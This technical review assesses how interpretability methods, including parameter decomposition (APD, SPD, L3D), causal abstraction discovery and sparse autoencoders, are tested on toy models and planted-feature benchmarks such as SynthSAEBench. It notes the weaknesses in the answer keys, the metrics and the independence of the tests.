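These scores are optimistic in some ways. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the carry labels to pick the best cluster from all the directions, chose the clustering settings that worked best on synthetic data, and excluded outliers when calculating recall. The results therefore show that POLCA's output included a good carry cluster, but not that someone without the labels could have identified it. Even a perfect cluster would show only that the network learned to carry in a distinctive way, not that it has a separate mechanism for carrying.

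### Recovering skills from training checkpoints

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues applied a related idea to a task they call Number Naming. The network reads the digits of a number, such as 346, and writes its name in English, "three hundred forty six". The rules are simple and well understood, so researchers can judge whether a group of inputs makes sense. But the network learns from ordinary examples, without a mechanism planted in its weights.

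The network was a three-layer transformer with about 29,000 parameters, which they trained on 300 numbers of up to six digits. For every word it had to predict, they estimated how much each stretch of training reduced the loss through each layer. They call this quantity the priority, *P*. It is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients in that layer, one for the word and one for the whole training set. They then approximated each layer's priorities by a sum of simple patterns:

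*P*(*e*, *t*) ≈ Σ *a*_*q*(*e*) ρ_*q*(*t*), summed over candidate quanta *q*

Here *a*_*q*(*e*) is 1 if prediction *e* needs quantum *q* and 0 otherwise, and ρ_*q*(*t*) describes when the network learned that quantum. The procedure adds one quantum at a time and stops when the next would explain less than 3% of the layer's original squared error. Unlike gradient clustering, the method allows for polygenic inputs, because a prediction can need several quanta.

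The procedure found 13 candidates, but it found 22 with a threshold of 1%. It treats each layer separately, so a skill that the network learns across two layers would appear as at least two candidates.

On held-out data, the 13 candidates explained 45% to 53% of the squared error, depending on the layer. A decomposition with the same number of patterns that didn't require yes-or-no membership or non-negative curves explained 75% to 79%. This is partly because about a fifth of the total priority was negative, meaning that training had temporarily made a prediction worse. The assumption that a prediction either needs a quantum or doesn't therefore leaves out much of what happened in training.

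Minniti and colleagues next built a smaller model out of the 13 candidates and trained it to imitate the original network at 200 points in its training. Given the correct preceding words, the two models chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. They differed more on complete names, where the original got 70.3% right and the smaller model got 45.7%.

To find out what the parts do, they searched for a simple description of each one, such as "the previous word is *hundred*", and tested it on new predictions. Each of the 13 candidates has three "writers", units that add to the output. The best description had an F1 score above 0.7 for 23 of the 39 writers, but they scored each writer only on predictions where its candidate was already active. For the candidates, the best description reached 0.7 in 6 of 13 cases. Some descriptions mention surface features, such as the length of the number, so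 the candidates could partly reflect how the input looks rather than how the network computes the answer.

The copy had no part that reliably handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002. The original network also made its largest errors on these numbers, so the method may have correctly found nothing. Minniti and colleagues note that the original might still handle zeros with a mechanism spread over many parts.

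Deleting the four connections between candidates lowered the copy's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the connections matter in the copy, but they may not exist in the original. Minniti and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether interventions on the copy reflect mechanisms in the original network, and whether the same candidates appear in other training runs.

They also wrote a program for the task, with 20 quanta and 25 connections between them. They trained a model to follow the program and used its internal signals as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. This raised the transformer's accuracy on complete names from 84.9% to 94.7%, and its layers lined up best with the program steps they were meant to match. They did not use the program as an answer key for the 13 candidates. It would have been unreliable, because the network in which the candidates were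 found was not trained to follow the program's steps. Running the discovery method on the transformer trained with the extra targets would be a stricter test, since researchers would know which quanta to expect and could first check by intervention whether the network uses them.

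## Testing methods that split the network into parts

Grouping inputs can show which predictions share a mechanism, but not what the mechanism is. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms by splitting the network's weights into parameter components that add up to the full weights. The standard first test uses a network small enough to draw.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model of superposition in 2022. The network receives a list of feature values **x**, squeezes it into fewer numbers, and tries to restore the list:

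output = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

The matrix W has one column per feature. The small version has five features and two dimensions, so each column is an arrow in a plane. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Because features seldom occur together, some overlap between the arrows causes little error, and the arrows often form a regular pentagon.

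Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength. Multiplying by WᵀW gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours in the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. If every bias is −0.31, the ReLU sets every output except the first to 0. The first falls to 0.69, which the network can partly correct by making the arrows longer.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, treats the five columns of W as the network's mechanisms. More exactly, each mechanism is a copy of W in which every column but one is zero. There are three reasons for this choice:

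- When only one feature is present, its copy can replace W with almost no change in the output. The other columns contribute only interference, which the bias and the ReLU remove.
- The five copies add up to W.
- Each copy has rank one, the simplest kind of matrix. It reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction.

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, cannot find these five pieces. W has only two rows, so the method returns at most two pieces.

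The answer key is approximate, because some interference remains when several features are present. It may also list too many mechanisms. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a trained network may leave out some features, depending on the data and the number of dimensions, and their columns in W are then at or near zero. Researchers should therefore check W before counting its columns as mechanisms.

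### APD keeps only the most important components

APD trains a set of components in four steps, which it repeats on batches of inputs:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output on each input.
2. Keep the *k* most important components, run the network with only those, and penalise any difference from the original output (the minimality loss).
3. Penalise the components in use for having a high rank (the simplicity loss).
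4. Penalise any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights (the faithfulness loss).

The total is

loss = faithfulness + β · minimality + α · simplicity

The simplicity loss sums |λ|^*p* over the singular values λ of each active component, with *p* at most 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. The loss favours a few large values over many small ones.

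The most troublesome setting is *k*, which the researcher must choose in advance. It is an average over a batch, so it can be a fraction. In the five-feature model, an input contains 0.25 features on average, and the APD experiment used *k* = 0.211. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the average is 2, but the experiment used *k* = 1. So knowing exactly how often the features occur is not enough to determine *k*. The weight on simplicity, α, was 0.7 in the small model and 20 in the large one.

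For the small model, the researchers also had to compute the importance estimates from the decomposed network instead of the original one, a change that did not help in their other experiments. They call training in this setting very brittle and attribute this to the heavy interference in two dimensions.

### SPD removes components at random

Bushnaq and colleagues designed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, partly to get rid of *k*. SPD cuts each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents from the start:

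W ≈ Σ **U**_*c* **V**_*c*ᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from the direction **V**_*c* and writes to the direction **U**_*c*. A very small auxiliary network sees how strongly the current input activates **V**_*c* and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance, *g*_*c*, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

mask = *g*_*c* + (1 − *g*_*c*) · *r*, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1

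A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is. At 0.2, the mask can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1. At 0, SPD may remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all. There are four losses:

- the difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights
- the change in the output when SPD applies masks to every matrix at once
- the change in the output when it applies masks to one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal
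- the sum of *g*_*c*^*p* over all subcomponents, which pushes the importances towards 0

The last loss pushes SPD to mark as few subcomponents as possible as necessary, and the second and third penalize it for marking a necessary one as unnecessary. This check is stricter than APD's, which tries only one reduced network per input. Over many training steps, SPD tries many random combinations of removals, so removing a subcomponent marked as unnecessary has to be harmless whichever others are missing. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to do damage.

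SPD still requires choosing the number of subcomponents, the weight of the importance loss and the value of *p*. The importance weight was 0.003 in the small model and 0.0001 in the large one, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that its exact value mattered much less than that of *k*. The number of subcomponents can be set higher than needed, because SPD shrinks the surplus ones.

However, a mechanism with a rank above one, or one that spans several layers, consists of several subcomponents, and SPD does not group them. In the toy models, the researchers could group them by eye because they knew the mechanisms. They acknowledge that other networks will need a clustering algorithm, which would bring back many of the problems of grouping inputs.

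The two methods' scores on the columns of W were:

| Model | Method | Mean max cosine similarity | Mean L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD and SPD both found all the directions, but APD's components were 7% to 11% too short, while SPD's were within about 1% of the right length. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests that APD's simplicity and minimality losses conflicted, so that components shrank and each picked up small amounts of the others. SPD doesn't penalize the size of its subcomponents, so its training doesn't push them to shrink.

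The larger model provides the better evidence, since random directions would score nearly as well on cosine similarity in two dimensions.

### A hand-coded network

The APD experiments also include a network with hand-written weights, so the correct decomposition is known without an argument about what a trained network does. The network computes four wavy functions of one number, each switched on or off by its own control bit. Each function has its own ten neurons, usually spread over two layers, so a perfect decomposition would sort the weights into four groups, one for each function.

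APD got this only approximately right. Most weights in each component belonged to one function, but some components contained weights that the network did not have, and some output weights ended up in the wrong component. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes this example as cherry-picked from many runs and reports that minor changes in settings led to very different results.

The researchers suspect that APD struggled because nobody had trained the network. They may be right, but APD's doing worse where the correct answer was more certain is still a concern. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test SPD on this network, though that test would have been informative.

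### The hidden-identity model

Sparse autoencoders often suffer from feature splitting, where a larger dictionary returns finer features with no obvious place to stop. The same thing can happen with an auxiliary network trained to imitate a layer. If the layer applies one linear map to all its inputs, the auxiliary network can keep adding units for ever narrower kinds of input, even though the layer treats them all the same way.

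*Interpretability in Parameter Space* argued that parameter decomposition avoids this problem, because its components have to add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the argument by inserting an identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, into the middle of the toy model:

output = ReLU(WᵀIW**x** + **b**)

The identity matrix acts the same way on every feature, so it should count as one mechanism. In the small model it has rank two, so SPD needs two subcomponents to represent it. With one more for each of the five columns of W, the correct total is seven subcomponents. In the large model the correct total is 50, with 40 for the columns of W and 10 for the identity matrix.

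The identity matrix I cannot be split into five rank-one parts, one per feature, that each pass on their own feature's arrow unchanged. Each part would need a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, for a total of 5, but the trace of I is 2. The natural choice of part for a feature with arrow **v** is the matrix **vv**ᵀ. In a pentagon, the five such matrices add up to 2.5 times I. Multiplying each by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then each part passes on only 40% of its own feature.

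SPD returned the expected number of sizeable subcomponents in both models, although it had spare ones it could have used to split I further. The columns of W again had a cosine similarity of 1.000, with L2 ratios of 0.992 in the small model and 1.031 in the large one. Many different pairs of rank-one matrices add up to I, so cosine similarity does not apply to its pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues instead checked the number of pieces and their sum.

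This is good evidence that SPD does not split features just because it has room to. But it covers only the simplest possible linear map, and the pieces of I still had to be recognised as one mechanism.

The result for APD is much less informative because Bushnaq and colleagues report only that it failed to learn the true mechanisms in this model, without giving scores, settings or examples. APD could have split the identity matrix, mixed it with the features or failed to converge. The theoretical argument also applies to APD, so the problem is probably its training procedure rather than the idea of components that sum to the network's weights.

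Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and choosing settings so that SPD recovers the matrix as a single component. This would put a planted mechanism inside a realistic network. But a mechanism used to choose the settings can't also test them independently, and settings that suit a mechanism needed on nearly every input might not suit mechanisms that are rarely needed.

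### L3D splits up gradients

In April 2025, between APD and SPD, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed a method that decomposes gradients and not the weights. They call it L3D. It works as follows:

1. Take an input, and use the network's output on another random input as a reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. This shows which changes to the weights would move the first output towards the reference or away from it.
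3. Convert the gradient into one score for each "subnetwork", a direction in the space of weights, and keep only the largest scores.
4. Rebuild the gradient from the subnetworks that remain, and adjust them to reduce the error.

The loss is the length of the error relative to the length of the gradient:

loss = ‖gradient − rebuilt gradient‖ / ‖gradient‖

L3D's subnetworks all have length 1, and their signs are arbitrary. Unlike parameter components, they don't have to add up to the network's weights, so L3D lacks the constraint that rules out a five-way split of the identity matrix. The researcher has to choose the number of subnetworks, their rank and the share of scores to keep. Chrisman and colleagues kept 10% of the scores in all their toy models.

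They tested L3D on the toy model of superposition and three harder networks:

| What the network learned | Expected subnetworks | Subnetworks allowed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore 5 features from 2 dimensions | 5 | 5, rank 1 | 19% |
| Mix 10 features in fixed proportions | 10 | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% |
| Mix 30 features that occur in groups of 5 | 6 | 8, several ranks | not stated |
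| Square each of 5 numbers | 5 | 5, rank 2 | 32% |

In the toy model of superposition, each subnetwork was nearly parallel to the direction for one feature. The reconstruction error was still 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are present. So a substantial error does not mean that a decomposition is wrong.

The second network computes A**x**, where A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. It has only five hidden dimensions for ten features, and each output depends on every feature, so the weights for different features overlap. Each subnetwork should contain one feature's contribution to all ten outputs. Chrisman and colleagues calculated the coefficients implied by each subnetwork and compared them with A. They matched closely (*r*² = 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement up to scale).

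This is a stronger test than reconstruction error, because L3D had no access to A. But A describes the task, not the network, which may not be able to learn A exactly with five hidden dimensions. Some of the remaining disagreement could therefore be the network's error rather than L3D's.

### Ranks and numbers that L3D did not settle

In the third network, the five features of a group are always present or absent together, so each group's mechanism should have rank five. Chrisman and colleagues allowed eight subnetworks because L3D often got stuck without spare ones. In the rank-three version they show in detail, six subnetworks matched the six groups and the other two were never active.

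However, L3D did not reveal the expected rank. Rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, probably because the features are always positive when present. If five such features are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the single direction given by their sum accounts for 80% of their average squared size. A researcher who used reconstruction error to choose the rank could easily choose rank one and conclude that the mechanisms were simpler than they are.

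The fourth network has four hidden layers and squares its inputs, so its loss changes less predictably as the weights change. L3D still found one subnetwork for each of the five numbers. The error was high, at 32%, probably because of the settings. Keeping 10% of the scores from five subnetworks leaves an average of half a subnetwork per input, and Chrisman and colleagues say at least 20% would have been better.

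They also tried this network with 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank one. With three, L3D covered only three of the five numbers. With more, each subnetwork still handled only one number, but the error fell, so it would not have shown that five subnetworks were enough.

### Intervening on one subnetwork

If a subnetwork is a separate mechanism, moving the weights in its direction should change only the outputs that depend on it. Chrisman and colleagues tried this on 1,000 inputs. In the toy model of superposition, the matching feature's output changed most, and features with overlapping arrows changed a little. Moving the weights far enough switched the matching feature off.

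The effects were also specific in the squaring network. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights far along one subnetwork, other outputs began to change, but the intended output still changed far more. When they moved the weights along several subnetworks at once, the corresponding outputs changed mostly independently.

These interventions are the best evidence for L3D in the toy models. L3D learns only from gradients, which describe the effects of tiny changes, so it might have failed with larger ones. The interventions show that a subnetwork controls a particular output, but not that it includes all the weights that produce that output.

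### Discovering high-level variables

A list of weight components is still far from an explanation such as "check whether the number is even". For the InterpBench networks, a researcher supplies an explanation of that kind at the start. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn such an explanation from a network's activations.

The method searches for a small set of high-level variables, or factors, that form a causal abstraction of the network. In a causal abstraction, changing some neurons and then reading off the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the factors directly. The method assumes that neurons influence one another only through the factors, with some neurons feeding a factor that then feeds other neurons.

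Many sets of factors could fit the same network. For example, splitting one factor into two might have no observable effect. Saulus and colleagues therefore add the anchor assumption, which requires that for every factor, at least one neuron feeds only that factor and at least one neuron receives input from only that factor.

Suppose factor P feeds neurons 4 and 5, and factor Q feeds neurons 5 and 6. An earlier neuron that feeds only P influences {4, 5}, one that feeds only Q influences {5, 6}, and one that feeds both influences {4, 5, 6}. The anchors, which feed only one factor, have the smallest sets, and each of these sets contains exactly the neurons that one factor feeds. If every earlier neuron fed both factors, the only set would be {4, 5, 6}, which a single factor would explain equally well.

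Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the pattern of influence determines how the factors connect, except for their order. The factors' values are less certain because, even in the simplest linear case, the data can't determine a factor's scale or zero point, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

They tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They generated five graphs for each kind of system. For each graph, they trained at least 60 models with different settings and starting points, then kept the one that best fit held-out data. This selection is fair because it doesn't use the true factors.

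The score was the mean correlation coefficient between the values of the learned and true factors. It averaged 0.83 over the 13 kinds of system in which a perfect score of 1 was possible. As a baseline, Saulus and colleagues mixed the learned factors together at random for six of these kinds, which lowered the scores from 0.73–0.93 to 0.58–0.65. The method clearly does better than a random mixture, but the scale effectively starts at about 0.6 rather than 0.

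Saulus and colleagues also made the test easier by generating every graph to satisfy the anchor assumption and by giving the method the correct number of factors. They leave the effect of a wrong number to future work.

### A network that tests divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3, but nobody planted those steps. They ran their method, set to find three factors, on the 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that allows for curved relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for unrelated ones, such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11.

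The unrelated concepts are too easy a control, because a factor that only copied the network's answer would also score close to zero on them. That factor would still score well on the expected concepts, since divisibility by 6 has a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and about 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The score of 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is well above what copying would produce, but the score of 0.32 for divisibility by 3 is below it.

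The proof also does not explain why the method should find arithmetic concepts in these networks, where every neuron in one hidden layer connects to every neuron in the next. If we consider only which neurons are connected, two factors are enough, one between each pair of neighbouring layers, and neither would have anything to do with divisibility. If the method does find arithmetic concepts, it is probably because it prefers sparse connections and because some neurons affect one another more strongly than others.

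### Tests designed by a method's own developers

The toy model of superposition has the most independent origin of these testbeds, since Elhage and colleagues built it before parameter decomposition existed. Its answer key is less independent, because the argument for treating the columns as mechanisms is that they are faithful, minimal and simple, and APD and SPD search for components with those same properties. A cosine similarity of 1.000 therefore shows that SPD's training reaches the solution its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that the three properties identify mechanisms in general, although the columns are a natural choice and other researchers might well have chosen them too.

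The circularity is worse when the correct mechanisms are less obvious. Another toy model computes more functions than it has neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure what the mechanisms in one of its matrices were, and they relied largely on SPD's own output to decide.

L3D's developers designed three of its four test networks. They made the inputs sparse so that each input would need only a few computations, as L3D assumes. The simulated graphs of Saulus and colleagues satisfy the anchor assumption for a similar reason. Such tests can expose a poor method, but success on them doesn't show how well the method works when its assumptions don't hold.

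Comparisons between the methods are also not fully independent, because Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey helped to write all three parameter decomposition papers. This probably made the comparison of APD and SPD more competent, since the people running APD knew it well, and they were open about failed runs and poor settings. But it also means that much the same group defined what a mechanism is, chose the networks and judged the results. L3D and SPD share a testbed, but Chrisman and colleagues report errors in rebuilding gradients, while Bushnaq and colleagues report cosine similarities and lengths, so we can't tell from these numbers which method did better.

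None of the three papers uses multitask sparse parity or an InterpBench network, but neither testbed has an answer key detailed enough to check weight components. A test would be more convincing if one team built a network and kept its answer key private while another team chose the settings and ran the decomposition. The network could include some mechanisms that share neurons, some with a rank above one, and some that are active on nearly every input.

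## Testing sparse autoencoders on planted features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features, which are smaller units than skills. A text being about tennis could be a feature, while summarising a match report is a skill that probably draws on many features. Researchers have run their largest planted tests on these autoencoders and compared the results with those from language models.

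An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies an activation vector **x** by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. The few that remain are the strengths *z*ᵢ of the active latents. The decoder has one direction **d**ᵢ for each latent and adds them up:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

Training adjusts both parts to make the sum as close to **x** as possible while keeping few latents active. If the network really does store features as directions and add them together, the hope is that the decoder will end up with the same directions. The variants differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low:

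- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each vector.
- BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, so some vectors can use more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold that a latent must exceed.
- Matryoshka trains the first latents to reconstruct the vector on their own, then larger and larger sets, which encourages general features to come first.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

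### Good reconstruction, almost no features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder variants on the 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions described earlier. That is 32 features per dimension, whereas previous planted tests typically used about two. But they made the test easier by setting the number of latents (3,200) and the target number of active latents (20) to their correct values.

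The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average vector. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 0.67 of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good, but they recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted directions. Only 3 of the directions had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

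In a second setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four variants explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also think its success is an artifact of the simple setup, because on a real language model a trained TopK autoencoder scored little better than versions with random parts. This second conclusion seems too strong, because their main point is that the usual scores don't distinguish good features from random ones. Similar scores therefore don't show that TopK's features were bad.

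### Why reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery

In the simplest case, two features always occur together, and one latent pointing along their sum reconstructs both perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate such features. However, the features in this test were independent, so the failure must have had another cause.

One likely reason is that a large dictionary can approximate almost any vector. Suppose all 3,200 latents pointed in random directions. The closest one to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting its contribution would remove about 0.35², or 12%, of the vector's squared length. Doing this 20 times would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%. By this rough calculation, 20 well-chosen random directions could explain about 90% of the variance without matching any feature. An ordinary encoder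 would do worse because it picks all its latents at once, but explaining 0.67 of the variance is still weak evidence that it recovered the features.

The uneven frequencies are another problem. In the second setting, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances and the rarer half account for less than 1%, so an autoencoder can ignore that half with almost no increase in its loss.

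Perfect reconstruction would be much better evidence. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical result that if every set of 2*k* directions in a dictionary is linearly independent, a vector has at most one exact description that uses *k* of them. Random directions in 100 dimensions meet this condition for *k* = 20. The planted features would reconstruct the vectors exactly, since Korznikov and colleagues added no noise. The three failing variants were therefore far from the best possible reconstruction, and poor training may have contributed to their failure as much as the objective did.

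Real autoencoders never reconstruct perfectly, though. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that with some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate and still activate different latents on the same input. So an autoencoder that has learned the right directions may still activate its latents on the wrong inputs.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder explained 0.85 of the variance, while one whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points explained 0.79. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the constrained autoencoder's 73,728 latents could reach a given feature is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The constrained autoencoder scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72 for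 the trained one. However, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at editing in 20.

### Making planted features more like real ones

Features in language are not independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built SynthSAEBench, whose 16,384 features overlap, occur together and depend on one another. They generate each vector as follows:

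1. Start with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, pushed slightly apart. The average feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.
2. Draw one random number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers, and turn on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature appear in 40% of vectors and the rarest in 0.05%.
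3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature turns off if its parent is off, and at most one child of any parent stays on. "Dog" needs "animal", for example, and excludes "bird".
4. Give each active feature a strength, scaled by its parent's strength if it has one, and add up the directions.

About 34 features are active at a time, and the standard test uses autoencoders with only 4,096 latents.

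Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the results with five findings from language models. Some of these findings relied on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a concept.

| Finding on language models | Result on planted features |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka does well on quality measures but reconstructs poorly | Best F1 (about 0.88) and best-matching directions, but low explained variance |
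| Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on quality measures | Highest explained variance, but poor F1 and poorly matching directions |
| Probes detect concepts better than latents do | Average F1 of 0.97 for probes on the 4,096 most common features |
| More active latents mean higher recall and lower precision | Same pattern |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | Nearly equal |

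This is good evidence that the benchmark captures something about real autoencoders. The first two patterns also held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, so they don't depend on one particular choice of settings. But the agreement is only on which variant does better, not by how much, and the developers knew all five findings before they built the benchmark.

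Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their four variants on the same benchmark. TopK matched the planted directions best, with a mean max cosine similarity of 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka was the worst, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and they used a different measure and 15 to 45 active latents. Neither 20 nor 100 is close to the true average of 34, which may have hurt some variants more than others. It will remain unclear which variant is best, even on planted features, until someone runs them all under the same conditions.

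### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

Overlap between features should make reconstruction harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by keeping the 16,384 features but changing the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every variant except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, even though its F1 and the match between its directions and the planted ones got worse.

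They call the overlap superposition noise and conclude that Matching Pursuit fits this noise instead of learning the features. The calculation with random directions suggests how. The closest of 4,096 random directions removes less than 2% of a vector's squared length in 768 dimensions but about 5% in 256. Over 25 picks, that adds up to roughly a third of the variance in 768 dimensions and nearly three quarters in 256. Matching Pursuit can exploit this because it recomputes what is left after every pick.

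Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this might explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat. A more powerful encoder has more ways to reconstruct a vector from the wrong directions. Stronger correlation between features had a similar but milder effect. It raised explained variance for most variants and slightly lowered F1, probably because one latent can stand for several features that tend to occur together.

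### Testing the benchmarks themselves

On language models, researchers have to rely on indirect measures of quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, in *SAEBench*, collected several into a standard suite. Chanin used planted features to check three of them:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few latents. High accuracy suggests that those latents represent the concept.
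- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for detecting one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms detection of that class more than of related ones.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example in which every doctor is male. It then deletes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

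Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, five variants at each of seven sparsity levels, and built versions of the three tests from planted features. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the mean correlation coefficient, which compares an autoencoder's directions with the planted ones. A correlation of 1 means that the autoencoders fall in the same order on both, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Chanin assumed that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, and used rarer features as a control, for which a good measure should show little correlation.

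| Measure | Latents used or deleted | Common features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing did best, and its correlation rose to 0.87 when the concepts were combinations of common features. But on single features, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though the quality of their directions varied widely, from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore little help in deciding which of two good autoencoders is better.

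TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents was no better than chance. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but at that setting 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect oracle whose latents are the planted features. At 500 latents, SCR tended to give worse autoencoders higher scores. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Results on Gemma-2-2B support this recommendation. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on. These scores alone can't show whether the autoencoders got worse or the measures are at fault. The planted test makes the second explanation more likely, at least for SCR. For TPP with 500 latents, the two results conflict, because its correlation with quality in the planted test was positive.

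The check has limits. Chanin counted a measure as successful if it tracked either the directions or F1, and sparse probing's correlation with F1 was −0.22 on single features with 16 latents. The check also can't test automated interpretability scoring, in which a language model describes each latent, because planted features have no meaning to describe. That scoring is one of the measures on which Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines did nearly as well as trained autoencoders.

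### The assumption that features are linear

The main objection to all of these tests is that, like sparse autoencoders, they assume activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If language models store some concepts differently, for instance along curved surfaces, these tests can't show whether an autoencoder can find those concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply with the lower-bound argument mentioned earlier. They conclude that non-linear features can't be the only reason autoencoders do badly on language models, because no variant recovered the planted features perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that correlated features would only have made their test harder.

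These replies are convincing only if the planted problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, and it may be harder. Korznikov and colleagues' test has one active feature for every five dimensions, while SynthSAEBench has about one for every 23, and neighbouring features in their test overlap more than twice as much. Nobody knows which values match a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in a synthetic test.

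The replies also don't help when an autoencoder succeeds. In a follow-up post, *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, one of the benchmark's developers describes having Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model, search for better autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, partly by adapting an encoder from a 2010 paper that the developer had never heard of. The match between directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the 0.87 the developer got by training 4,096 directions with the true activations supplied.

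So far, these gains have not clearly carried over to language models. At the setting that worked on the benchmark, the new encoder seemed to break on language models, and at gentler settings any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise. The developer suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one set of planted features and plans to use a more varied collection. Properly testing a single change on language models can cost more than $1,000, so the gains may still be real.

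Researchers can also test the linear assumption on real models. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that larger autoencoders should recover a growing set of the most common features if the assumption holds and the sparsity and training data are suitable. Many of a small autoencoder's features should therefore reappear in every larger one. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features found with 4,096 latents also appeared at every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features.

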